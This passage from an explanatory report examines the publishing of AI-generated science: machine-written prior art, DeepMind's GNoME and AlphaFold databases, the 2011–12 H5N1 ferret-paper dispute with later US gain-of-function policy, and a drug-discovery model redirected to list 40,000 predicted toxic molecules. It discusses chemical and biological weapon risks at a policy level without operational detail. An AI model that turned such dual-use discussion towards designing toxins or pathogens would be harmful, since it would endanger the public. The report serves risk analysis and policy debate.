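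Villasenor describes how a company could use the same method to collect patents rather than block them. The company trains a model on everything written about its field, publishes a huge database of machine-written inventions, and relies on the one-year grace period in American patent law. During that year it uses AI to search the database for promising entries and applies for patents on them, while the database blocks everyone else. Hosting would cost little; he cites a cloud service with about two terabytes of temporary storage for some $460 a month. The scheme works only if the database counts as prior art and the company can claim to have conceived an invention it first noticed months after publishing it. Villasenor thinks the law should reject both. Still, machine-written prior art may be a poor weapon against monopoly, because the richest companies can afford the most machines to produce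 it.

### Whether anyone checks for hazards

Neither Reben's description of All Prior Art nor the All the Patents website mentions screening for hazardous content. Any lack of screening probably does little harm, because both projects draw on patents that anyone can already read, and Reben's program recombines their text at random without singling anything out. Screening would also be laborious, since even a good filter would wrongly flag millions of entries in an archive of that size.

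The same habit would be much riskier with a model that designs working molecules or organisms. *The recognition pathway*, an article on patents and AI-assisted gene editing, argues that patent examination is already poorly placed to assess the biosafety risks of organisms designed by AI. A defensive publisher avoids even that examination. The US government can order a patent applicant to keep a dangerous invention secret, but someone who only posts a list online has filed no application that could trigger such an order.

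Reforming the law of prior art could make this problem worse. At present a vague text may block a patent because courts presume that it gives a skilled reader enough detail to make the invention. If courts dropped that presumption, defensive publishers would have to include that detail for their texts to block patents. This would be an improvement for something like a bicycle hinge, but the text that best blocks a patent on a toxic compound would also be the most useful to someone who wanted to make it.

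## Open databases of AI-predicted materials and proteins

Google DeepMind has published two of the largest collections of AI predictions in science, one of crystals and one of protein structures. DeepMind wanted researchers to use its predictions, whereas the people who published machine-written patents mainly wanted to block others. Biologists in most countries now use the protein structures, but chemists are still arguing about whether the crystals are new.

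### How GNoME chose its crystals

Batteries, solar panels and computer chips depend on inorganic crystals, which chemists have traditionally found by slow trial and error. GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) is a set of neural networks that predict a crystal's energy. A crystal tends to decompose if its atoms could reach a lower energy by rearranging into other compounds, so researchers call it stable if no known alternative made from the same atoms has a lower energy. On a graph of energy against composition, the stable crystals form a lower boundary called the convex hull.

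*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways of generating candidate crystals. The first replaced some or all of the atoms of one element in known crystals with another element, producing more than a billion candidates. The second started from a chemical formula and, if the formula looked promising, tried 100 random arrangements of its atoms. Neural networks discarded candidates whose predicted energy was too high. The team checked the rest with density functional theory, a slower physics calculation, and retrained the networks on the results. After six rounds, the share of candidates that passed the check had risen from under 6% to over 80% when the networks had a structure to work from, and from under 3% to 33% when they had only a formula.

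The team found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with everything in earlier databases. Only 381,000 of them remained stable when the new structures were also compared with one another. Before this work, 48,000 stable crystals were known. DeepMind released the smaller set, which *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) described as having the best chance of being made in a laboratory. Other researchers had already made 736 of the predicted crystals independently.

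The announcement also equated the 2.2 million structures with nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. That figure seems to be based on the pace of earlier computational projects, which had added 28,000 materials in a decade, or 2,800 a year. At that pace, the 381,000 would equal about 136 years of computational prediction, not laboratory work.

### Whether the crystals were new

Two experimental chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), soon challenged the announcement in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*. They looked for compounds that were credible, novel and useful, and found "scant evidence" of any that were all three. They read 250 entries in a small online showcase and picked ten at random from the full database. For each of the ten, they found a known crystal with essentially the same structure.

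Critics' main objection to GNoME's predictions concerns very similar metals, such as zirconium and hafnium. In a real crystal, atoms of these two metals would almost certainly be scattered at random over the same positions. GNoME's calculations assume a temperature of absolute zero and leave out heat's tendency to mix atoms, so they give each metal its own place. The result looks like a new crystal, but a chemist who tried to make it would probably get the ordinary mixed one.

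Cheetham and Seshadri also counted more than 18,000 entries containing promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute quantities. Another 23,500 contained technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these entries make up about 11% of the database. But the two chemists thought the underlying approach was sound and expected some of the entries to be novel.

A sample of ten entries is too small to rule out tens of thousands of new structures. If a quarter of the database had no known counterpart, ten random entries would still include none of these entries about 6% of the time. The sample does show that close relatives of known crystals are common in the database.

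DeepMind told 404 Media, for *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, that it stood by all its claims. It said that scientists had independently made hundreds of the crystals, and that it had deliberately put different elements into known structures. The second point is reasonable, since a known structure with different elements is still a new compound, but it does not address the objection about mixing.

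Later work has estimated how often that objection applies. For *Learning Crystallographic Disorder* (2025), Jakob, Walsh and colleagues trained a program on experimentally measured crystals to recognise compositions whose atoms tend to mix. It was correct for about 90% of the crystals held back from training. Applied to GNoME, it predicted that 80–84% of the entries would be mixed in reality. Jakob and colleagues consider this estimate quite uncertain because GNoME's compositions differ so much from the training data. They still call such databases invaluable, partly because the ordered version of a crystal gives some idea of the real one's properties.

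In *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions*, Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that only 0.73% of a sample of 50,000 GNoME entries were ordered versions of an already recorded mixed crystal. They treat this as a lower bound, because chemists have hardly explored many of GNoME's combinations of elements and so have no record to match. The two results are compatible. Most of the crystals would probably come out less ordered than predicted, but there is no proof that chemists already had the mixed version of most of them.

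The dispute has since widened to duplicate entries. *AI makes mistakes with duplicate structures that haunt crystallography databases* reports that by late 2025 critics were calling for *Nature* to retract the GNoME paper, which had around 1,000 citations. Counting duplicates requires agreement on when two crystals are the same, and specialists do not fully agree. Kurlin complains in *Duplicate dilemma* that a newsletter article on near-duplicate crystal structures used the term more than ten times without defining it.

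### Attempts to make them

In its announcement, DeepMind cited A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, as a sign of how quickly predictions could become materials. A-Lab mixes powders, heats them and identifies the products by X-ray. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy et al., 2023) reports that A-Lab made 36 of 57 target compounds in 17 days. DeepMind's announcement gives the number as more than 41. The targets came from the Materials Project, an older public database, and the team used DeepMind's data to cross-check their stability, so the experiment was only partly a test of GNoME.

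A-Lab was also a poor test of novelty. A group including Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London concluded that it had discovered no new materials. Yamazaki and colleagues later confirmed that 22 of the 35 compounds they examined had a known mixed version. The current version of the A-Lab paper describes the targets as new to the laboratory, meaning absent from its training data, and counts a partly mixed product as a success. By those definitions, A-Lab did what its builders say, but a chemist looking for a new battery material would want stricter ones.

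*Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) compared GNoME with experimental records and found seventeen of its predicted crystals that chemists had recently synthesised. Matches like these, and the original 736, are good evidence that GNoME can predict real crystals, but weaker evidence that publishing its predictions helped, because the people who made the 736 had not seen them.

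Researchers who start from a list of AI predictions still have a lot to do. Helix (2026), a science magazine at Northwestern University, describes a team that removed compounds with rare or toxic elements from a list of AI predictions and chose six to pursue. The team reported one new crystal, a compound of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen.

### The AlphaFold database

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and this shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the chain's sequence fairly easily, but finding its shape by experiment may take years. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence. In 2021, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), a public institution, opened a free database of these predictions. A year later they expanded it to more than 200 million structures, covering nearly every catalogued protein.

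According to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes*, version 6 contains 241,070,489 structures. To match the current catalogue of protein sequences, the institute added about 66 million structures and removed 39 million, or 18% of the earlier version. AZoLifeSciences' *AlphaSync Brings Continuous Updates to Global Protein Structure Predictions* (2025) explains that predictions go out of date when biologists discover or correct a sequence. In March 2026 the institute and its partners began adding millions of predicted protein complexes, which are groups of proteins joined together, as Instruct-ERIC's *Millions of AI-Predicted Structures Added to AlphaFold Database* (2026) announced.

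EMBL, the institute's parent organisation, says the database has over three million users in more than 190 countries. AI News reports a DeepMind count of over 10,000 infectious-disease papers that cited AlphaFold in five years. These figures show wide use, but they don't measure how useful the predictions were, because a paper may cite AlphaFold only in passing and a user may learn nothing from a visit.

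Matt Higgins and his colleagues at Oxford had spent years studying a protein on the surface of the malaria parasite, but their X-ray images were too blurred to guide a vaccine. In TIME's *Google’s AI Lab, DeepMind, Offers ‘Gift to Humanity’ with Protein Structure Solution*, Higgins said that AlphaFold gave them a sharp view of the protein and let them begin testing new vaccines against it. DeepMind had given the team access to AlphaFold itself, so the example shows the benefit of the tool as much as that of the database, which lets other researchers look up a protein's shape without running AlphaFold.

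AlphaFold's predictions are probably easier to use than GNoME's because biologists usually already know which protein they want to look up and can ignore the other 241 million entries. A chemist who wants a better battery has to choose among hundreds of thousands of crystals without knowing which ones anybody can make. AlphaFold's entries also give a confidence level for each part of the protein, so a biologist can see when to do an experiment instead.

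### What DeepMind asked before releasing it

DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts in biology, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights and other fields about AlphaFold. Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues (2022), in *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release*, say that the company was initially cautious about both accidents and deliberate harm. After the discussions, it concluded that AlphaFold would not make causing harm with proteins meaningfully easier, because many practical barriers remained. Many of the experts argued strongly for free and widespread access, though future advances would need their own careful evaluation.

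DeepMind had considered leaving out predictions in which AlphaFold had little confidence, but the experts also convinced it to include them with clear labels. A publisher that screens only for quality might have left them out and lost useful information.

This is DeepMind's own summary of advice from people it chose, and the company had an interest in a successful release. Its accounts were also not entirely consistent. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, told reporters in 2022 that the company had been careful with viral proteins because of the risk assessment, but a spokesperson later told TIME that it had excluded them for technical reasons. The gap has since narrowed, and the AlphaFold Database now credits three collections of predicted viral structures, including one called the Viral AlphaFold Database. Leaving viruses out was a weak safeguard anyway, since DeepMind had also published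 AlphaFold's code.

DeepMind consulted experts again for AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version. By then the company could also draw on early evidence of how people were using AlphaFold 2, according to Google DeepMind's *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024). The GNoME announcement mentions no comparable review of misuse.

### Known proteins and newly designed ones

The experts' reassurance depended heavily on the database's contents, which are predicted shapes of proteins whose sequences were already public. Biologists already knew that some of these proteins were harmful. A predicted shape is especially useful to someone designing a drug or vaccine that must fit the protein. It could also help someone with bad intentions, but the marginal risk is small because the protein was already known.

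A newly designed sequence may describe a protein that has never existed. Its publisher may not know everything the protein does, and companies that check DNA orders against known threats may not recognise the sequence. Ewan Birney, then director of the European Bioinformatics Institute, said in 2022 that letting people find a protein's structure was far less risky than giving them a drug-discovery algorithm. The risk from AlphaFold's code falls somewhere between the two, since users can run it on their own sequences.

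### What share proves useful, and who pays to find out

Nobody knows what share of either collection is useful. The 736 crystals made independently are about one in 500 of GNoME's stable predictions. This is not a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the others. Cheetham and Seshadri pointed out that nobody had demonstrated a function for any of GNoME's entries. If each of three million AlphaFold database users had opened 20 structures that no other user had opened, three-quarters of the structures would still never have been opened by a person, though programs might have processed them.

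A low share need not matter much, because storing an unused protein structure costs little and nobody can say in advance which one a malaria researcher will need. Checking the predictions is the larger burden, and it mostly falls on people other than the publisher. At A-Lab's original pace of 57 targets in 17 days, one such laboratory would need about 310 years to try all 381,000 crystals once, and A-Lab had chosen targets that can be handled in air. Cheetham told 404 Media that no chemist would live long enough to sort through all 2.2 million structures. Schoop added that chemists know the properties of only a fraction of the 50,000 or so inorganic crystals already on record, so predicting those properties might be more useful than predicting more crystals.

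DeepMind paid to generate the predictions, and public institutions now share the cost of keeping them available. Some of the checking could take much less effort. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* describes a program that, within a few seconds, found close matches in the experimental database for all 43 crystals reported by A-Lab. A publisher could run a check like that before release so that thousands of readers wouldn't have to repeat it.

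### Whether anyone has traced harm to them

In September 2022 Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote that DeepMind knew of no misuse of AlphaFold or harm related to it. Nobody seems to have publicly traced misuse or harm to the AlphaFold database or to GNoME since. This is encouraging after several years and millions of users, although someone quietly looking up a structure for a bad purpose would be hard to detect. DeepMind is still concerned about its newer systems. Google DeepMind (2026) reports more than 15 partnerships over the previous year aimed at preventing misuse of its models and at detecting and responding to outbreaks.

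## The bird flu papers and the rules that followed

DeepMind chose for itself what to release. In December 2011, American officials tried to influence such a choice by asking two journals to leave parts out of two papers on bird flu. The journals published revised versions the following year with the methods and data included, but the dispute still shaped American rules on dangerous biology for the next fifteen years.

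### The request to remove details

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. From 2003 to 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) received reports of 604 confirmed human cases, 357 of them fatal, according to *Making avian influenza aerosol-transmissible in mammals* (2012), a chronology that the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Implementation Support Unit wrote for the convention's members. The virus did not spread easily from person to person, and virologists wanted to know whether it ever could.

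Two teams produced versions of H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led the team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one at the University of Wisconsin. Such work is called gain-of-function research because it gives an organism new or stronger properties. It is also dual-use research, because the results could help people prepare for a pandemic or cause one. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both projects. Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, reportedly without specifying the mutations. He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

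The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, to read both manuscripts. In November the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. *The NSABB Recommendations* (2012) explains that the board had heard from flu and public health experts and judged that the possible harm outweighed the benefits. The US health department endorsed the advice on 20 December. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) described the recommendations as non-binding and said the government was working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need. The editors of both journals agreed to omit the details if such a system existed.

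In January 2012 a *New York Times* editorial called the research "An Engineered Doomsday". Nearly forty leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments and later extended it to about a year. On the day of the announcement, 18 virologists asked the board to reconsider its advice.

### The reversal

The WHO invited 22 experts to Geneva in February. They included Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of the institute that had funded them, according to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). The group was therefore hardly neutral. It favoured publishing both papers in full, after a safety review and a plan for explaining the work to the public. It concluded that redaction was "not viable", according to the consensus statement in The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012). The chair of the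 American board, who had attended, said publicly that he was disappointed.

Fouchier and Kawaoka then revised their manuscripts, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March. Fouchier had clarified that ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die of it. The board also received a classified security briefing and unpublished information about how the virus was changing in the wild. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

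NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains both sides' reasoning. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near future, and that knowing the specific mutations might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. It also feared that other countries would stop cooperating on flu if the United States withheld useful results. The six dissenters considered Fouchier's paper "immediately and directly enabling" and doubted its benefits would arrive soon.

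The two sides disagreed about a fact as well as about values. The majority did not think the mutations in the papers produced a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air, but the minority thought Fouchier's appeared to. All of them had read his manuscript and questioned him. NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012), a draft report from that November, acknowledged that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

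Some people also questioned how the board had reached its decision. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained in a letter that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the result they wanted. The health department accepted the new advice on 20 April, and *Nature* printed Kawaoka's paper on 2 May.

### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier still needed an export licence from the Dutch government before he could send the details outside the European Union, as the health minister had said in March. According to slides published by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office, the American debate had taken the government by surprise, and a licence seemed to be the only tool it had.

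Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains that the requirement covered applied but not fundamental research in the life sciences. Fouchier risked up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000 if he published without a licence. He said in mid-April that he would publish anyway, but a week later decided to apply under protest. The government granted the licence on 27 April, four days after holding an international meeting on the risks, and *Science* printed his paper in June.

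Erasmus Medical Center challenged the requirement in court. A district court sided with the government in September 2013, but an appeal court annulled that ruling in mid-2015 because Fouchier already had his licence and there was nothing left to decide. The Dutch courts therefore never settled whether a government may require an export licence for a scientific paper.

### Why redaction failed

The American government never produced the system for sharing the details. In March 2012 officials told the board that they were still looking for one. In November the board wrote that the only choices were still to publish a result openly or to restrict it severely, for example by classifying it. The editors' agreement depended on the sharing system, so the redacted papers could not go ahead without it.

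Such a system is a form of managed access and would have been hard to build in a few months. Somebody would have had to decide which laboratories in which countries qualified, bind them to secrecy and deal with leaks across borders. The experts in Geneva doubted that anyone could do this quickly under so many national and international laws.

Restricting the details was also politically difficult. Many of the people who might have used them worked in Asia and Africa, where H5N1 was circulating. In 2011 the WHO's members had adopted a framework for sharing flu viruses and the benefits of research on them. An American list of approved readers might have kept some countries from reading the findings of laboratories they supplied with viruses. The WHO warned within days of the redaction request that the affair could undermine the framework.

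Redaction would also have left in print the most important finding, that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, which Fouchier had already announced in Malta. In Bostrom's terms, that finding was an idea hazard, while the details to be removed were a data hazard. The board noted that both teams had used well-known techniques, so other skilled virologists might well have worked out the missing details themselves. Redaction could still have delayed less skilled people, and it was probably best suited to stopping them.

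Delaying publication might have worked better than permanent redaction. In its draft report, the board suggests that a finding could wait until vaccines or treatments are widely available. This requires no list of approved readers, but the wait might last many years. The board's main lesson was that institutions should identify dangerous projects before they begin, because it is very late to start arguing about the risks once a manuscript reaches a journal.

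### How the arguments have aged

Supporters of publication expected it to help health officials recognise dangerous strains early. Laboratories now compare new H5N1 samples with lists of worrying mutations, which draw on these two papers among many others. But the dissenters had warned that surveillance was too weak to catch a dangerous strain in time, and they seem to have been right that it was weak. When H5N1 got into American dairy cattle, it spread for months before anyone identified it in March 2024, mainly because hardly anyone was testing cows for flu, which a better list of mutations would not have fixed.

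The argument that publication would help with vaccines has held up less well. The board's majority hoped that the papers would guide decisions about which strains to put in vaccines and how much to stockpile. But health agencies choose strains mainly based on which viruses are circulating, and it is hard to name a vaccine that exists because of the two papers. The papers did strengthen the general case for preparing for an H5N1 pandemic, but the redacted versions would have done that too.

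The argument that other scientists should be able to check the work has probably held up best. For weeks, newspapers described the virus as both deadly and airborne, and even the board's specialists needed Fouchier to clarify what he had found. He corrected this account by presenting more data to other flu researchers. Readers of a redacted paper would have found it much harder to dispute his claims or his critics' fears.

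The risk of an accident comes mainly from doing the experiments, but publication can add to it by encouraging more laboratories to repeat them. In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories mishandled anthrax, shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1 and found forgotten vials of smallpox. Nobody fell ill and none of this involved the ferret viruses, but the incidents weakened confidence that good laboratories would contain such viruses. Nobody seems to have traced an outbreak to either team's viruses.

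No one has publicly linked an attack to either paper. This is only weak evidence against the dissenters' fear of misuse in the near term, because biological attacks are very rare anyway. If the papers had created a 1% chance of an attack each year, the chance of fourteen years without one would still be 0.99^14, or about 87%.

The papers are also still in print, while the people who might misuse them have better tools than they had in 2012. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, called for compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They warned that a lack of knowledge has kept biological weapons out of reach and that AI may erode this barrier, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). A board that asks only about near-term misuse will miss the risk that a paper becomes easier to misuse years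 after it is published.

### The 1918 virus and horsepox

The same American board had already approved publication in a similar case. In September 2005 it reviewed papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, which had killed tens of millions of people, and concluded that the journals should print them openly, which they did that October. The technologists Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy wrote in the *New York Times* that publishing the virus's genome was extremely foolish, and compared it to publishing the design of a weapon. The case attracted much less official attention than the ferret papers later did, although the 1918 virus was already known to spread among people.

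The 2018 horsepox paper drew more criticism from biosecurity specialists. A Canadian team had recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox that may be extinct in nature, and hoped to use it in a safer smallpox vaccine. *Science* declined the paper, partly because reviewing its dual-use risks would have been a burden. *PLOS ONE* published it after the journal's dual-use research committee approved it. Critics argued that the paper made it easier to recreate smallpox, and that the benefit was small because smallpox vaccines already existed.

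One journal's refusal achieved little once *PLOS ONE* accepted the paper. This looks like the unilateralist's curse, although *PLOS ONE* could not have kept the idea secret by refusing too, because the team had already told the WHO and reporters what it had done. No American funding rule applied to the project, which took place in Canada with support from a private company.

### US policy from 2012 to 2026

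The United States issued its first general policy on dual-use research on 29 March 2012, while the board was reconsidering the ferret papers. It required agencies to review the work they funded on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. A companion policy in 2014 set duties for universities and other institutions.

In October 2014, after that summer's laboratory accidents, the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause lasted until December 2017. Under the framework that replaced it, the health department reviewed proposals for research likely to produce an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and could fund them if it judged the benefits worth the risk. It later approved new work in Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories.

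The Covid-19 pandemic made the debate much more bitter, since some people believe the virus came from a laboratory. In May 2024 the Biden administration combined the separate policies into one, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. Agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025, according to a Chinese news feature, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

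The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July, about ten months late. It ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" instead of only requiring a review. The term covers work with a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily or the return of an extinct one, if the result could seriously harm society. Projects that might produce such an outcome go to a single independent review body, which must satisfy itself that they will not meet this definition. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life science funding for up to five years.

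Under these rules, the ferret experiments and the reconstruction of the 1918 virus would probably not receive federal money. The government would no longer have to argue about publishing such results, because it would not have paid for them. The policy does not ban privately funded work; a ban would require further legislation. It leaves journals free to decide what to print, suggesting only that editors consider a stricter review than usual.

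Even some scientists who wanted tighter rules dislike the wording. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long called for more oversight, warned that the policy could be too loose or too strict, according to the feature on 虎嗅网. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thinks it will discourage infectious disease research in general. The American microbiologists' society objected that the banned categories are broad enough to weaken the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, points out that two parts of the policy differ on which institutions must set up their own review bodies.

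Much therefore depends on the guidance that agencies were supposed to issue by mid-November 2026. It is unclear whether they did. The 2025 suspension continues until both the guidance and the review body are in place. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own reviews.

### Whether the rules reach computer-only work

The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The policy applies in full once a proposal includes plans to make or modify a dangerous agent designed on a computer. The 2024 policy took a similar approach, encouraging institutions to oversee risky computational work without requiring it.

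A federally funded team could therefore generate a million designs without breaching the funding ban, which would apply only when somebody sought federal money to build one. This makes some sense, because most computational biology is harmless and many designs would not work. A strict rule could also delay vaccine research. But other people could build a published design, and they may have private money or live in a country with no such rule.

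Two passages in the policy come closer to regulating publication. Its definition of serious harm to society can include an information hazard, and it tells institutions to avoid releasing information that compromises national security. An agency might read the second as covering a list of dangerous designs, but the policy does not explain how to judge such a list. For now, the White House science office is to convene a group to monitor AI and biology.

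The Dutch approach could in principle reach further, because an export licence applies to the information itself rather than to a grant or a laboratory. A government could require a licence even for an untested design. The designer could argue that the work was fundamental research and therefore exempt, and because the Dutch ruling was annulled, there is little guidance on who would win.

### What changes with a million candidates

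Officials took four months to settle on advice about the two bird flu papers, and they still disagreed. The filter in the earlier example flagged about 10,000 of a million candidates. A board that spent one working day on each flagged candidate would need about 40 years.

More staff would not entirely solve this, because somebody has to know what an item is to answer the board's questions. In its draft report, the board asks whether a virus has become more dangerous, how soon it could cause harm, whether countermeasures exist, and how much more a person would need to misuse the result. A virologist can try to answer these questions for a virus that a laboratory has studied, but even the answer to the first is a guess for an untested design.

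The officials also knew whom to ask. Fouchier and Kawaoka could explain their results, revise their papers and join a pause, and Fouchier's explanation helped change the board's mind. Someone who publishes an AI-generated list may be anonymous, and even a cooperative publisher may know nothing about the entry that worries a reader.

Both authors depended on institutions that had some power over them. NIH had funded their work, and a threat to withhold future grants matters a great deal to a university laboratory but very little to a person with a rented computer and no grant. The editors of *Science* and *Nature* were also willing to hold the papers for months while governments argued. Someone who posts a list on a public server needs no editor's consent, and other people may have copied the list before any official hears of it.

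## The drug-discovery model that listed 40,000 toxic molecules

A small American drug company's software generated 40,000 molecules and predicted that they would be highly toxic. In 2022 the company's researchers publicly described how easy this had been. The company could have posted the list on a public server, but decided to keep the molecules secret.

### A request from arms control specialists

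The Swiss government has run a conference series called Spiez CONVERGENCE since 2014. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* explains that the series assesses whether advances in chemistry and biology affect the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. In 2020 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, of Raleigh, North Carolina, was invited to speak there about how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

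The company looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases. Its software proposes new molecules that might work as drugs, and normally avoids toxic ones. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, decided to see what would happen if they instead looked for toxic molecules similar to a known nerve agent.

The search took less than six hours on a 2015 computer. The results included several known chemical weapons and many apparently new molecules, some of which the software predicted to be more toxic than the nerve agent. Urbina said it felt surreal that the work was so much like the company's ordinary research.

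Ekins and Urbina wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line, and stopped. They did not narrow down the list, work out how to make any of the molecules, or make or test any. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that they were right to stop. He said that once they could show the threat was real, they had a duty to go no further.

### What the authors published and withheld

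Urbina and Ekins wrote a commentary with two arms control specialists, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in March 2022. The commentary reported the purpose, speed and scale of the search and outlined the approach, but left out the new molecules and the details of the method.

According to Ekins, in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, the authors first sent the commentary to *Science*, which did not accept it. They had used only software and data that anyone could get, and had already been careful about what they shared. The editors and reviewers at *Nature Machine Intelligence* still asked them to remove much of the remaining detail. The reviewers could see the withheld details, so a few people outside the company had a chance to check the work. The journal published the commentary early by mistake,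 and the authors found out from blogs.

Redaction was much easier here than for the bird flu papers, because hardly anyone had a legitimate need for the 40,000 molecules and the warning made sense without them.

Ekins says that some people emailed him to ask for the molecules, and that the company would never share the list. He does not say who they were, and some may only have been curious. The list remained a risk for as long as the company kept it. Ekins and his co-authors remarked that they could easily erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them. It is unclear whether they erased the molecules.

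### What the number shows

The 40,000 figure that made the headlines reflects how the program was run more than how much danger it created. A program that proposes molecules will usually propose more if it runs for longer, and the total also depends on how toxic a molecule must look to be counted. A laboratory that made and tested one molecule a day would need about 110 years to get through them all.

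*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of drug design, points out that the exercise showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design program towards harm and how many results the search then produces, but did not show that any particular molecule on the list is toxic.

Many of the predictions are probably wrong. Software learns to predict toxicity from molecules that laboratories have tested. It is generally less reliable for unfamiliar molecules, and many of the 40,000 were quite unlike the ones it had learned from. Picking the highest scores also favours one kind of mistake, because the list includes harmless molecules that the software wrongly rates as deadly but leaves out deadly ones that it wrongly rates as harmless.

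The best evidence that the list was dangerous is that it included real chemical weapons, even though the software had not learned from any data about them. Ekins regards this as validation, and it does show that the search reached a dangerous class of molecules. But the team was looking for molecules similar to a known nerve agent, so finding its close relatives is weak evidence about the thousands of less familiar entries.

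### From a listed molecule to a weapon

Someone who stole the list would first need to find a molecule that was as toxic as predicted. They would then have to make it, without a published procedure if it was new. They would need ingredients and equipment, some of which governments control, and would have to avoid poisoning themselves. They would then have to make enough of it, keep it from breaking down and get it to their victims.

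*Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* quotes Margaret Kosal of Georgia Tech as saying that such chemicals are difficult to make and store even when they are well known. It is harder for new ones, because nobody has studied their properties. Drug companies have a similar problem. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) notes that many promising drug candidates fail in trials or turn out to be impossible to make at a reasonable cost. A poison does not have to pass a safety trial, so the comparison probably makes a poisoner's task look somewhat harder than it is.

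The figure of 40,000 can't be converted into an estimate of harm, because nobody knows how likely each molecule is to get past the obstacles to its use. Suppose, for illustration, that each had a one-in-ten chance of getting past each of four obstacles: the prediction must be correct, the molecule must be produced, the controlled ingredients must be obtained, and the product must be delivered. About four molecules would get past all of them, and someone who stole the list would not know which four. If the chance at each obstacle were one in twenty, the expected number would fall to a quarter of a molecule.

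AI may also be lowering some of these obstacles. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans such weapons. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by its scientific advisers, explains that would-be producers have historically needed long practical experience as well as ingredients, equipment and suppliers. Software can now help plan the chemistry, and customers can send experiments over the internet to automated laboratories. The report cites a RAND study that found 15 organisations offering this service. An authority that watches only for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment may therefore miss some of this activity.

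Someone using these services still needs ingredients and a means of delivery, and a laboratory can refuse an order. But an argument from 2022 that relied on the chemistry being difficult is weaker now.

### Objections to the warning

Several critics thought that the authors had warned about the wrong thing. Von Csefalvay argues that existing chemical weapons are lethal enough that there is little need for new ones. The best-known attack by a private group supports this argument, since Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, made a nerve agent that had existed for decades. A group that copies a known weapon doesn't have to find out whether it works, as it would with a predicted molecule.

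A new molecule might still appeal to someone who wanted to get around controls or avoid detection. Von Csefalvay did not think the models of 2022 would help with that. The OPCW's advisers are less sure. They warn that known agents may have thousands of chemical relatives that are about as lethal but fall outside current controls.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, objected that the exercise proved too little. She told Scientific American that what works in theory has repeatedly failed in practice in past weapons programmes, and that regulation might be premature until someone showed that the technology could readily lead to weapons. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University said, in effect, that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up a weapons project.

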